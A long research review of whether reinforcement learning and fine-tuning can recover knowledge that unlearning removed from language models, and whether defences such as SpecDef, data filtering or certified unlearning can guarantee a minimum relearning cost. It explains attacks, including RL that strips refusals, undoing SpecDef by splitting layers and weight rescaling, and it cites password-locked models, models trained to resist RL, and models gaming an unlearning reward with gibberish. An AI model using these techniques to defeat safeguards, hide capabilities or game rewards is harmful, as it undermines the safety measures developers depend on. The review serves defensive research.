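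The dispute over whether RL creates abilities hardly matters for arbitrary facts, such as the name of a baker's dog, because a model can't work them out by combining skills. Wang and colleagues, who argue that RL does create abilities, accept that it may not add knowledge.

### Demonstrations, hints and search tools

An attacker can supply some of the missing knowledge instead of waiting for the model's first success. Cai and colleagues did this for mathematics. In each of three rounds, they found problems that a model rarely or never solved in 256 attempts, fine-tuned the model on a small set of worked solutions from a teacher model, and then trained it with the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO.

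Across five models, ordinary RL lowered the average share of problems solved within 256 attempts by 0.5 percentage points, while RL with demonstrations raised it by 9.8 points. Of 538 problems the models had failed to solve before training, 226 became solvable, although 38 others stopped being solvable.

If unlearning only suppressed the knowledge, fine-tuning on a few demonstrations might be enough for the model to start giving the answers, and RL could then make it give them reliably. If the knowledge was removed, the demonstrations would have to contain it, and RL would mostly strengthen what they had taught. An experiment that uses both demonstrations and RL should therefore also report the score after the demonstrations alone. Otherwise, readers could mistake supervised relearning for an effect of RL.

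Hints work by raising the success rate during training. If a hint raises it from 0.001% to 5%, the share of informative groups of 16 attempts rises from 0.016% to 56%. Hints can help unlearned models even without further training. In Zhao, Luo and colleagues' *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026), step-by-step instructions raised one unlearned model's average success rate from 30% to 73%. But RL with hints may only teach the model to follow hints. The attacker would have to withdraw them gradually, and a fair test would leave them out.

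Search tools change the prediction most for removed facts, because the model can look them up. RL would reward it for finding the right page and copying the answer, which it could learn to do without storing the fact in its weights. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) distinguishes this kind of open-book training from recall without outside sources. An attacker may not care where the answer comes from, but researchers have to test the model with search switched off to find out whether the knowledge is back in the weights.

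## What have experiments with reinforcement learning shown?

Reinforcement learning (RL) has restored skills that researchers hid in a model, but there is very little evidence about RL attacks on unlearned models. Three searches of arXiv found no study that used RL to restore knowledge removed by a standard unlearning method, such as RMU or NPO, and also ran the same attack on a clean model. The searches didn't cover company reports, news or papers posted elsewhere, so such a study may exist.

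Researchers who develop unlearning methods mostly test them against supervised attacks. For example, *BLADE* (2026) introduces a method and finds that one pass of fine-tuning over the forget set weakens the unlearning. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) tested more ways to recover the forgotten material. Gradient ascent had lowered a 6-billion-parameter model's score on that material from 78.9 to 0, and fine-tuning raised it to 78.2. Storing the weights at lower precision, prompt attacks, jailbreaks and in-context recovery (which uses only the prompt) all failed to recover it.

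RL wasn't on that list. Because the prompts failed, RL might have few right answers to reward, but a model that scores 0 could still answer correctly once in a few hundred attempts.

### Using RL to unlearn

Several papers combine RL and unlearning the other way round, rewarding a model for *not* showing what it knows. *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, the probability $p_T$ of producing a forbidden token after $T$ GRPO updates satisfies

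$$p_T \le (1-c)^T\,p_0,$$

where $c$ is a small positive constant. The probability shrinks towards zero but never has to reach it. With $c = 0.01$, a token that the model always produced at first would have a probability of at most 0.00004 after 1,000 updates. An attacker using RL would then need at least 23,000 attempts per success, on average.

The defender also depends on sampling. Zhao and colleagues drew four answers to each question when they used GRPO to unlearn algorithms. Once a model reveals the knowledge in one answer in 1,000, only 0.4% of groups of four contain a revealing answer. If the answers are otherwise acceptable, the four answers in every other group receive equal rewards, so the group provides no training signal. Unlearning with RL may therefore stall while the model still occasionally reveals the knowledge, and an attacker who samples far more answers could find those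 cases.

### Reinventing a forgotten algorithm

Zhao's study also contains the closest thing to an RL attack on an unlearned model, although its purpose was different. The researchers wanted to know whether a language model could reinvent a famous algorithm, so they needed models that had forgotten one. The first version of the paper, from April 2026, covers ten algorithms and three models of 4 to 14 billion parameters. (The researchers have since revised it, and the success rates differ between versions.)

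The researchers unlearned one algorithm at a time. Supervised fine-tuning on about 3,000 examples first taught the model to act as if it didn't know the algorithm. GRPO then rewarded readable answers that neither revealed the algorithm nor made up a name for it. They added the readability and naming conditions because models had earned reward by writing gibberish or inventing names such as the "Voros algorithm". Afterwards, another language model judged answers to about 50 questions on each algorithm and found almost no trace of the knowledge.

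The unlearned model then had to write a program that solved a problem within strict limits on time and memory. It could submit up to 30 attempts in each trial, with feedback after each failure. Each algorithm had 128 trials at each of three levels of help: no hint, a high-level hint and step-by-step instructions. In 16 of the 30 pairings of model and algorithm, the model never succeeded without a hint. The strongest model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, failed on five of its ten algorithms.

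Zhao and colleagues ran RL on this model for one case from each of those five algorithms, each at a level of help where the model had never succeeded. They trained the model on the test problem itself for up to 30 steps with a batch size of 64. The reward was $1/T$ for a correct program that ran in $T$ seconds and zero for an incorrect one.

| Algorithm and its purpose | No hint | High-level hint | Step-by-step hint | Hint given during RL | Result of RL |
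|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore vote (find the majority item in a list) | 0% | 87.5% | 100% | None | No correct program |
| KMP (search a text for a phrase) | 0% | 10.2% | 18.0% | None | Correct but too slow, 2.12 s before and 1.80 s after |
| Manacher (find the longest palindrome) | 0% | 0% | 100% | High-level | No correct program |
| Prim (find the cheapest connecting network) | 0% | 0% | 100% | High-level | Correct but too slow, 2.22 s before and 1.77 s after |
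| Strassen (multiply matrices quickly) | 0% | 0% | 0% | Step-by-step | Succeeded on 5 of 8 versions of the problem |

The percentages are success rates before RL.

RL succeeded only on Strassen's algorithm, where the hint already contained the algorithm. The hint listed the seven products to compute, explained how to combine them and outlined the program. RL taught the model to turn those instructions into working code. This is useful to an attacker who has the instructions, but it is little evidence of whether RL can recover instructions the model has forgotten.

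On KMP and Prim, the model could already write programs that gave the right output, but too slowly. These programs earned rewards from the start, so RL had frequent rewards to learn from, and they became 15% faster on KMP and 20% faster on Prim. But small improvements can speed up a slow program that much without bringing it any closer to the missing algorithm. Frequent rewards help an attacker only if they favour answers that use the removed knowledge.

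For Moore vote and Manacher, no attempt earned a reward, and the researchers stopped the runs early. They had tried to keep the model learning by adding an imaginary perfect answer to any batch without a success. By the usual formula, 64 failures and one imaginary success give each failure an advantage of −0.125, which pushes the model away from what it has just tried but doesn't guide it towards the answer.

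Hints worked much better than RL in these cases. A high-level hint raised success on Moore vote from 0% to 87.5%, and step-by-step instructions raised it to 100% on Prim and Manacher.

The test conditions were unfavorable to RL, though, because the test covered one small model, stopped after 30 steps and included only cases with no earlier success. KMP with a high-level hint would have been a more promising place to start, since the model succeeded in 10.2% of those trials. At that rate, about 82% of groups of 16 attempts would contain both successes and failures.

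The experiment also can't show whether the unlearning had removed the algorithms, because it had no clean model. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some knowledge may have remained. They repeated the tests without hints after applying Lee and colleagues' damage-and-repair method, and the model could still solve the same five algorithms. But they set the damage at only $\alpha = 0.1$, while Lee's arithmetic models needed at least 0.55 before the method had much effect.

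### What 128 failures rule out

Some of the 16 pairings that never succeeded in 128 trials could still have given RL a usable signal. As with the factual questions in Yang's study, zero successes in 128 trials is consistent with a success rate $p$ of up to about 2.3%, the rate at which the chance of failing every trial, $(1-p)^{128}$, is 5%. At a true rate of 2%, a model would fail all 128 trials about 7.5% of the time. At that same rate, a batch of 64 attempts has a 73% chance of containing at least one success, and 30 batches would contain about 38 successes on average.

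The calculation also treats all the trials as equally hard, but the trials covered eight versions of each problem, or 16 trials per version if the researchers divided them evenly. Sixteen failures on one version rule out only success rates above about 17%.

The RL runs searched more thoroughly. If a full run made 64 attempts at each of 30 steps, it made 1,920 in total. No success in that many attempts would put the success rate below about 0.16%, assuming that training didn't change it. This limit applies to KMP and Prim, whose runs finished. The runs on Moore vote and Manacher ended early, so they give a looser limit.

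### Password-locked models

The best evidence that RL can bring back a hidden skill comes from *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, May 2024). The researchers trained language models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to restore the skill without the password.

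The main uncertainty in unlearning experiments is whether the skill is still in the weights. In this setup the password proves that it is, so the experiment tests whether RL can undo suppression but can't show what RL would do after real removal.

The main experiments used models of about 7 billion parameters and four tasks: programming, competition mathematics, explaining mistakes in code, and multiple-choice questions from MMLU. One of the RL methods, expert iteration, works like this:

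1. The model writes one answer to each of 640 problems.
2. A grader gives each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The 64 best answers become training examples, with ties broken at random.
4. The model trains on them by supervised fine-tuning, and the process repeats up to 50 times.

Another method, iterated DPO (direct preference optimization), ran for 12 rounds. In each round, the model wrote two answers to each of 1,100 problems and was trained to prefer the better one.

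Both methods recovered most of the hidden skill in programming and explaining mistakes, but only when the locked model's visible performance was already good enough. In mathematics, the locked model imitated a 1-billion-parameter model that rarely solved anything, and RL did worse. When the locked model produced tokens from a fixed random distribution, RL recovered nothing.

In expert iteration, a model with a 10% success rate gets about 64 right answers from 640 attempts, enough to fill the whole training set. At 1%, it gets about six, and the other 58 training examples are wrong answers picked at random. At 0%, it trains only on its own wrong answers.

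Random tokens are also the case closest to the gibberish that models unlearned with RMU or MaxEnt can produce on a forgotten subject. RL could fail against such a model even if it still had all the knowledge. A failed RL attack is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge was removed, unless supervised fine-tuning fails too.

Training on demonstrations was far more efficient than expert iteration, which generated and graded 32,000 answers in a full run. For tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden skill, though Greenblatt and colleagues trained on it for many passes. MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations, probably because a multiple-choice answer contains little information.

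Demonstrations from one area of mathematics also restored performance in the others, and training on one task could unlock another, sometimes even when the two had different passwords. Similarly, relearning some forgotten facts brings back the rest.

RL is more useful when the attacker has no good demonstrations. Greenblatt's team also fine-tuned the locked models on answers from an older 7-billion-parameter Llama model. The locked models ended up better than that Llama model but often stayed well below their own hidden level, regardless of the number of examples. Fine-tuning on mediocre answers and then running RL often reached high scores sooner than RL alone.

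The experiment may overstate how well RL would work against unlearning. The locked models imitated weak models that had themselves been trained to copy strong answers, which gave RL some successes to build on. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that more realistic cases might lack such successes. They also trained the strong models on the tasks beforehand, which may have made the hidden skill easier to bring out.

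In a smaller test with models of 18 million parameters, those locked from the start of training took two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as those locked later by fine-tuning. Most unlearning happens after pretraining, so it is closer to the weaker lock added by fine-tuning.

Some models have resisted RL for longer. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to resist RL. RL still raised one model's score on WMDP-Bio from chance to above 50%, but some others continued to resist.

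### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI ran the RL experiment with the largest budget to estimate how dangerous a determined attacker could make the model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker with strong technical skills and, for example, millions of dollars' worth of GPU time. That is at least 10,000 times the roughly $100 that O'Brien's fine-tuning attack would have cost, though OpenAI didn't say how much it spent on its own experiment.

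In biology, RL substantially improved the model's scores on many tests. The final model beat OpenAI's o3 by one point on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and did worse on OpenAI's other biology tests. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. In tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than the open-weight model DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, at which a model would give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

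OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open models. Its comparison with other open models favoured gpt-oss, because OpenAI had not given them the same training or tools. The comparison is also more than a year old, so it is weak evidence about the best open models now.

RL made little difference to performance in cybersecurity. Scores on professional hacking challenges rose slightly, but the increase was within the margin of error, and no version of gpt-oss did better than o3 on any of the tests. On harder exercises that required several steps through a simulated network, every model scored 0% without hints.

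Supervised training on successful attempts by a stronger internal model didn't help either. With password-locked models, by contrast, a few demonstrations could unlock a skill. This difference suggests that gpt-oss didn't have much hidden hacking ability. Wallace and colleagues attribute most failures to general weaknesses, such as managing time badly, misusing tools and giving up too soon.

OpenAI did not release the trained models or a detailed account of the training, to avoid helping attackers, so outsiders can't tell how much RL the gains in biology required.

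### Why gpt-oss is not a test of unlearning

OpenAI filtered harmful content, especially hazardous biology, out of gpt-oss's pretraining data instead of using unlearning. It reused filters built for GPT-4o. It also roughly halved the amount of text from several biology-related datasets. The model could still learn a great deal of biology from what remained.

Reducing gpt-oss's biology data seems to have had little effect. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model with similar general abilities whose biology data had not been reduced in the same way. They first trained o4-mini to stop refusing. In this comparison, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general abilities would predict.

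Casper and colleagues contrast this result with the success of O'Brien's filters and conclude that the effectiveness of filtering may depend heavily on how developers carry it out. They add that precise comparisons are difficult because developers often don't publish how much data they removed. Removing half the text on a subject may also have much less effect than removing nearly all of it, since a model may learn a fact from 50 documents almost as well as from 100.

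The gains in biology don't establish that RL restored missing knowledge either. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of them to removing refusals and letting the model look things up in a web browser. They suggest that further pretraining on the filtered documents might add more than RL did. If so, the model would gain the missing knowledge from the documents rather than from rewards.

### RL that removes refusals

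Refusal training leaves a model's knowledge intact, so RL can undo it just by rewarding the model for complying. When OpenAI did this to gpt-oss, the model's refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly 0%, while it kept its performance on general tests.

*Token Buncher* (2025) found RL more effective than supervised fine-tuning at making models give harmful answers, and it proposes a defence for developers to apply before they release a model or offer RL as a service. The result suggests that testing refusal training only against supervised attacks may underestimate the risk. It doesn't show that RL is better at restoring removed knowledge, because no knowledge had been removed from the models.

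Refusals can make a test of knowledge misleading. On one set of long-form biology questions, the released gpt-oss scored 0 because it refused to answer. After OpenAI's training, it passed the human expert baseline of about 20%. Those two scores alone don't show that RL restored lost knowledge, since the model could have scored higher just by no longer refusing. To separate the effects, the researchers also tested a version that they had trained only to stop refusing. Any gain over that version must come from something else, such as better use of the browser or more skill in biology.

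The distinction is less clear for unlearning methods that teach a model to say it doesn't know. JensUn trains the model to answer "No idea", and Zhao's method begins with similar examples. If the knowledge is still there, an attacker might not need to know the right answers, because rewarding any serious attempt could be enough to bring them back. A clean model given the same training would only start guessing. Comparing the two models on held-out questions would therefore be an easy way to test whether an unlearning method has done more than teach a new kind of refusal.

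### How large a direct test could be

Computing power isn't the main obstacle to a direct test of RL. O'Brien's 10,000-step attack used about $1.3 \times 10^{19}$ operations on a model of 6.9 billion parameters. In RL, the model needs about two operations per parameter to write each token and six more to train on it. The same amount of computation would therefore cover

$$\frac{1.3\times10^{19}}{8 \times 6.9\times10^{9}} \approx 2.4\times10^{8} \text{ tokens}.$$

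If each answer is 500 tokens long, that is about 470,000 attempts, or roughly 29,000 groups of 16. Even if the model were right only once in 1,000 attempts, about 470 of those groups would contain both right and wrong answers. In the longest runs in Zhao's study, the model made about 1,920 attempts, assuming each step covered 64.

The RL attack would cost more than the $100 estimated for O'Brien's attack, because generating answers one token at a time usually uses GPUs less efficiently than training on existing text. Most research groups could still afford it. They could run the same RL on an unlearned model, a filtered model and the original model, and avoid hazardous material by using a harmless subject such as medicine, as Rathi and Radford did.

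## Can any defence guarantee a minimum cost of relearning?

No defence for large language models appears to guarantee that relearning will take a minimum amount of effort. Optimisation theory shows how a developer could slow an attacker's training, but also how the attacker could speed it up again. Certified unlearning, which comes from privacy research, gives a guarantee that holds however long the attacker trains. But it covers listed records rather than a whole subject, and it only limits how much easier the unlearned model is to attack than a model never trained on those records. In any case, no guaranteed minimum could exceed the effort of training a new model from scratch.

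### Distance and curvature

Rosati and colleagues treat relearning as an ordinary optimisation problem. At each step of gradient descent, the attacker changes the weights by

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla \ell(\theta_t),$$

where $\ell$ is the attacker's loss, $\eta$ is the learning rate and the gradient $\nabla \ell$ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The theory assumes that the loss is smooth, meaning that the gradient changes by at most $L$ times the distance the weights move. A large $L$ allows sharp curvature, and where the loss curves sharply, a long step overshoots. The best fixed learning rate in this theory is $1/L$, and above $2/L$ training can diverge.

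At that rate, the number of steps $N$ that brings the gradient's length down to a small target $\tau$ is

$$N \ge \frac{L^2\,\|\theta_0-\theta_*\|^2}{\tau^2}.$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the released weights, $\theta_*$ is weights at which the loss is flat, and $\|\theta_0-\theta_*\|$ is the distance between them. Doubling either the distance or $L$ quadruples the number of steps. If the loss is also convex (bowl-shaped, so that any local minimum is also a global minimum), Nesterov's faster method needs about $\sqrt{2L\|\theta_0-\theta_*\|^2/\tau}$ steps, where $\tau$ is now the remaining excess loss.

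The inequality does not set a minimum number of steps, because its derivation shows only that this many are always enough, not that fewer would fail. For example, take a model with a single weight $\theta$, a loss of $50\theta^2$ and a starting value of 1. Here $L$ is 100, so for $\tau = 0.1$ the formula gives a million steps, but gradient descent with a learning rate of $1/100$ reaches the lowest possible loss in one. For some convex losses, no method that uses only gradients can do much better than Nesterov's, but to rely on this a developer would have to show that the attacker's loss is one of them.

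Rosati and colleagues consider three ways to slow an attacker down. The first is to trap the model at a bad local minimum, but these are rare in large networks and random noise can move a model out of them. The second is to increase the distance fine-tuning has to move the model, but that distance is usually short, and methods that tried to lengthen it haven't worked. The remaining option is to use the curvature of the loss.

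### Relearning convergence delay

Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, also use optimisation theory, but they measure the whole course of an attack. Their relearning convergence delay adds up the model's excess error on the forget set:

$$\text{RCD} = \int_0^\infty \big[\Phi(\theta_t)-\Phi(\theta_*)\big]\,dt,$$

where $\Phi(\theta_t)$ is the error after relearning for time $t$ and $\Phi(\theta_*)$ is the error of a fully retaught model. In practice they add up a finite number of steps. The result isn't a step count. A model whose excess error falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 over 10 steps has a delay of 5, and so does one that starts at 0.5 and takes 20 steps.

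For gradient descent on a convex loss, Tran and Woo prove that

$$0 \le \text{RCD} \le \frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_d}\big[\ell(\theta_u)-\ell(\theta_*)\big],$$

where $\theta_u$ is the unlearned model and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_d$ are the largest and smallest curvatures of the loss there. The right-hand side says how long the delay could be at most, and the only lower limit is zero. A developer could therefore raise the bound without making any real attack slower.

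The theory also makes strong assumptions. It assumes that the loss is convex, which isn't true of neural networks. It also assumes that training always reaches the optimum, whatever the starting weights, and that the ratio $\lambda_1/\lambda_d$ never rises during training.

Tran and Woo's unlearning method, which combines gradient ascent with noise in the weights, greatly delayed relearning in image classifiers retrained with gradient descent. They couldn't train the image generator Stable Diffusion with gradient descent, so they used the optimizer Adam. In that test, adding both components to two existing unlearning methods shortened the delay, from 538 to 517 and from 530 to 507. A bound for one optimizer may therefore be of little use against an attacker who uses another.

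### How SpecDef raises curvature

The largest singular value of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch an input. Rosati and colleagues prove that a network's curvature is at least some multiple of the largest singular value of a weight matrix inside it. The multiple depends on how the matrix lines up with its neighbours, and it can be zero.

They used this result to build SpecDef (spectral deformation), which a developer runs once before release:

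1. Pick a few weight matrices, usually five at random.
2. Split each one into its singular values $\Sigma$ and two rotations, $W = U\Sigma V^\top$.
3. Multiply the 25 largest singular values by a large number $\alpha$, which gives $\tilde\Sigma$.
4. Insert a new layer that shrinks the same directions by the same factor.

The two layers together compute what the original did:

$$W = \big(U\Sigma\tilde\Sigma^{-1}U^\top\big)\big(U\tilde\Sigma V^\top\big).$$

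Suppose a model has one weight and computes $y = 2x$. SpecDef could turn this into $y = 0.0001 \times 20{,}000 \times x$, which gives the same output. Adding 0.0001 to the first number now doubles the output, whereas adding it to the original weight would have changed the output by only 0.005%. The attacker therefore needs a very low learning rate to avoid wrecking the model. Many language models learn nothing at rates below $10^{-6}$, so if $\alpha$ is large enough, any rate high enough for the model to learn will also wreck it.

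In tests, SpecDef worked against an attacker who didn't adapt. Without it, a Llama model unlearned with ELM passed 60% on WMDP-Bio within 26 to 120 steps, depending on the learning rate. With $\alpha$ at 10,000, every run at all five rates broke the model after an average of 10 to 13 steps, while scores were still near 20%. Muon, the strongest of three curvature-aware optimizers, also broke the model in every run once $\alpha$ reached 100,000. Even with $\alpha$ at a billion, SpecDef changed scores on ordinary benchmarks by no more than about a point.

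A multiplier that is too small can help the attacker, because it makes the gradients larger without making training diverge. In a LoRA attack on the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss, the undefended model took 580 steps to reach the target at the lowest learning rate. With $\alpha$ at 1,000, the runs ended after 16 steps on average with a mean score of 67%, although at least one run broke the model.

SpecDef also blocks legitimate fine-tuning, a main reason for releasing weights. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that it is easy to undo, because an attacker who spots the extra layer can multiply the two matrices back together. They didn't try to disguise the layer because they had found an attack that works without spotting it.

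### Undoing SpecDef by adding layers

The attack reverses SpecDef's method by splitting each weight matrix into $k$ matrices that share its stretching equally. Let $M$ be the largest singular value of any of the model's $n$ weight matrices. Rosati and colleagues prove that an attacker can reduce it to $M^{1/k}$ by adding at most $(k-1)\times n$ linear layers, without changing the model's outputs.

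If $M = 10{,}000$, setting $k = 2$ lowers the largest singular value to 100, since $100^2 = 10{,}000$, and adds at most $n$ layers. Setting $k = 4$ lowers it to 10, since $10^4 = 10{,}000$, and adds at most $3n$. For a model with 32 weight matrices, these limits are 32 and 96 extra layers. If the developer squares $M$ to 100 million, the attacker can get the same singular value by doubling $k$. The developer can raise $M$ with almost no effort, but the number of layers the attacker adds grows only with the logarithm of $M$.

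Rosati and colleagues tested this on a Llama model with one defended matrix:

| Multiplier $\alpha$ | Layers the attacker had to add | Steps to pass 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 | 130 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 100 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 3 | 30 |

In these runs, the attack succeeded whenever the $k$-th root of the multiplier was about 316 or less, and training diverged whenever that root was 1,000 or more.

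Defending every layer increases the resources an attacker needs. For a model of 360 million parameters with $\alpha$ at 10 million, the attacker needed about ten times as many parameters as the defended model had. Memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes, and the time per training step rose from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. But without SpecDef, 10 steps had been enough to remove this model's refusals, and 10 steps at the slower speed take only 75 seconds.

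### Does the limit cover methods that remove knowledge?

Rosati and colleagues also argue that the attack works against any defence that relies on unlimited curvature. Their proof assumes that the network alternates weight matrices with simple activation functions, and that the inputs, the activation functions and the functions' first two derivatives are all bounded. Under these assumptions, only the weights can raise curvature without limit, and adding layers can lower it again. Attention and normalisation layers don't exactly fit these assumptions, but the researchers argue that they are close enough.

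In one place, the paper extends its conclusion to any open-weight defence that maximises the attacker's training time, but the theorem doesn't support that. Adding layers changes how easily a model trains but adds no knowledge, so it can't restore a fact that is missing from the weights. A method that removes knowledge could lengthen an attack by increasing the distance to $\theta_*$, and the theorem sets no limit on that distance.

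The paper's appendix gives a narrower conclusion, that the theory doesn't rule out RMU, NPO, TAR and similar defences as a class. It reports that models defended with these methods have nearly the same singular values as the original Llama, so the defences don't work by raising curvature.

The appendix also suggests that these defences survived the lowest learning rates in the team's sweep because unlearning may leave the loss unusually flat for the attacker's data, so small steps achieve little. To test this, the researchers multiplied singular values in 20 layers by just 10 and attacked again. The RMU model, which had withstood 510 steps, failed after about 23. A fair test of unlearning should include this rescaling, since it needs no forget data and leaves the model's outputs unchanged.

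O'Brien and colleagues' filtered model also failed against a different attack. It had resisted 510 steps of six questions each, but at the same learning rate it passed 60% in around 200 steps of 160 questions each. Rosati and colleagues suggest that filtering may have made the gradients misleading. A simpler explanation is that the second attack used about 32,000 questions, counting repeats, while the first used about 3,000.

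### Removal doesn't guarantee slow relearning

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) proves that relearning would not have to be slow even if an unlearning method removed everything.

Suppose a model's early layers have learned from harmless chemistry to output $x = 1$ for one type of molecule and $x = -1$ for another. A final weight $w$ turns this into an answer, $wx$. If $w = 0$, the answer is always zero and reveals nothing. An attacker now trains the model to label the first type 1 and the second −1, using the loss $\tfrac12(wx-y)^2$, where $y$ is the right label. At a learning rate of 1, a single step takes $w$ from 0 to 1, and every answer is right. One step is enough because the early layers already distinguish the two types, so only $w$ has to change.

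Deeb and Roger's definition of removal is still useful. If the weights and the attacker's data together contain no information about a fact, the model can produce it only by luck, however long it is trained. Exact removal would therefore guarantee that held-out facts stay lost, but not that the model would be slow to learn material the attacker provides.

The researchers then questioned the evidence for filtering. In an attention layer, a model multiplies the outputs of two matrices, called the query and key matrices. Multiplying one by 8 and dividing the other by 8 changes none of the model's answers, but it does change how the model trains. They fine-tuned O'Brien's 6.9-billion-parameter models on WMDP-Bio questions for 293 steps of stochastic gradient descent, with and without such rescaling:

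| Model | Query matrices multiplied by | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 1 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 1 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered | 8 | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 61.5% | 42.7% |

The table doesn't fully support their conclusion that the resistance O'Brien and colleagues measured is just an artefact of how the weights are parameterised. Rescaling closed the gap on the training questions, but six of the original 15 points remained on the held-out ones. Each result averages only three runs, which varied by several points. The main comparison also applies the helpful rescaling only to the filtered model, whereas a fair measure of relative relearning cost would use the best attack on each model. Stochastic gradient descent is especially sensitive to scaling, and the proof of how rescaling affects training doesn't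 carry over directly to optimisers such as AdamW.

An attacker can rescale a model before training it, using almost no compute, so a guaranteed minimum number of training steps would have to hold for whichever version of the model trains fastest. Testing a few attacks can't establish such a minimum. In *DETER*, for example, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) suppressed medical knowledge throughout pretraining, and their 1-billion-parameter model then took over 20 times as many fine-tuning tokens to relearn it as a model protected by filtering alone. That is a long delay, but the result doesn't show that every attack would take as long.

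### A guarantee that survives any amount of training

Certified unlearning doesn't try to make training slow. It aims to make the unlearned model $\theta_u$ statistically hard to tell apart from a clean model $\theta_c$. The procedure adds random noise, so the same request could produce many different models. In the definition that Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025) use in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, the procedure achieves $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-unlearning if, for every set $S$ of possible models,

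$$\Pr[\theta_u \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\theta_c \in S] + \delta,$$

and the same holds with the two models swapped. When $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both close to zero, nobody can reliably tell which of the two they have.

The guarantee survives anything that anyone later does to the model, which is known as the post-processing property. *Certified Unlearning in Decentralized Federated Learning* (2026) gives the short proof. Applied to a relearning attack, it goes like this:

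1. Let $g$ be the whole attack, including its data, settings and number of steps. It turns a starting model $\theta$ into a final model $g(\theta)$.
2. Let $W$ be the set of final models that count as a success for the attacker.
3. Let $S$ be the set of starting models that the attack turns into successes. Then $g(\theta)$ is in $W$ exactly when $\theta$ is in $S$.
4. Apply the definition to $S$. If the attack succeeds on the clean model with probability $p$, then

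$$\Pr[g(\theta_u)\in W] = \Pr[\theta_u \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\theta_c\in S]+\delta = e^{\varepsilon}p+\delta.$$

If the attack involves chance, the same argument works for each random seed, and averaging over the seeds gives the same bound. The bound doesn't depend on how many steps the attack takes, and it holds for reinforcement learning as well as supervised fine-tuning.

Suppose $\varepsilon = 1$ and the attack succeeds on the clean model 5% of the time. It then succeeds on the unlearned model at most $2.718 \times 5\% = 13.6\%$ of the time, plus $\delta$, or about 14%. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the limit would be 5.5%. With $\varepsilon = 3$ the formula gives just over 100%, which is no constraint, and the swapped inequality still allows about 95%.

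### What the certificate leaves out

The strength of this guarantee depends on $p$. If the attacker has the removed material, $p$ approaches 100% as the attack budget grows, and the certificate then allows the attack to succeed on the unlearned model too. If success means reaching 60% on WMDP-Bio within 1,000 steps, the certificate guarantees only that the unlearned model is not much more likely to succeed than the clean one. In effect, it guarantees a relative relearning cost near 1, but not a high cost for either model.

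The certificate also covers only the records that the developer lists. Koloskova and colleagues distinguish their aim from removing a whole topic, such as Harry Potter. If the developer lists 1,000 papers but the retain set contains another 1,000 with the same facts, the clean model will still learn those facts. To cover a dangerous skill, the developer would have to list everything that teaches it, which is the same labelling problem that makes pretraining data filtering difficult.

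The certificate also does not guarantee a useful model. Koloskova and colleagues mostly take $\theta_c$ to be a retrained model that has gone through the same noisy procedure, rather than an ordinary one. A procedure that set every weight to zero would therefore satisfy the definition perfectly, since the result would be the same with or without the forget set.

### Why certificates are expensive

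The simplest certified method shrinks the model's weights, taken together as one long vector, to a length of at most $C_0$. It then adds random noise to every weight with variance

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{8\,C_0^2\ln(1.25/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.00001$, the typical noise on each weight is 9.7 times $C_0$, the maximum length of the whole weight vector. Across 6.9 billion weights, the noise vector would be about 800,000 times as long as the weight vector, making the model useless.

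Koloskova and colleagues instead spread the noise over many steps of fine-tuning on the retain set, so that training can repair some of the damage. They also cap the size of each gradient. Unlike the proofs for earlier certified methods, theirs doesn't assume that the loss is convex or smooth. But *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (Dolgova and Stich, 2026) tested the method on a small image classifier, and accuracy fell from 88% to below 20%. It hadn't recovered after 300 more steps of ordinary fine-tuning. Dolgova and Stich's version adds noise to one block of weights at a time and loses much less accuracy on small image datasets. They acknowledge that certified unlearning still scales poorly to very large models.

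Dolgova and Stich also argue that some certificates can't be much cheaper than retraining. Suppose a procedure runs for a fixed number of steps, far fewer than retraining would take, and its certificate holds for *any* two sets of starting weights. Starting from the trained model, it produces a good model 95% of the time. Now start it from random weights instead. The certificate says that the results must be almost indistinguishable, so the chance of a bad model is at most

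$$e^{\varepsilon}\times 5\% + 2\delta,$$

or about 14% when $\varepsilon = 1$. The procedure would then turn random weights into a good model in far fewer steps than retraining, which contradicts the assumption that retraining takes longer. So either the procedure takes about as long as retraining, or it can't guarantee a good model.

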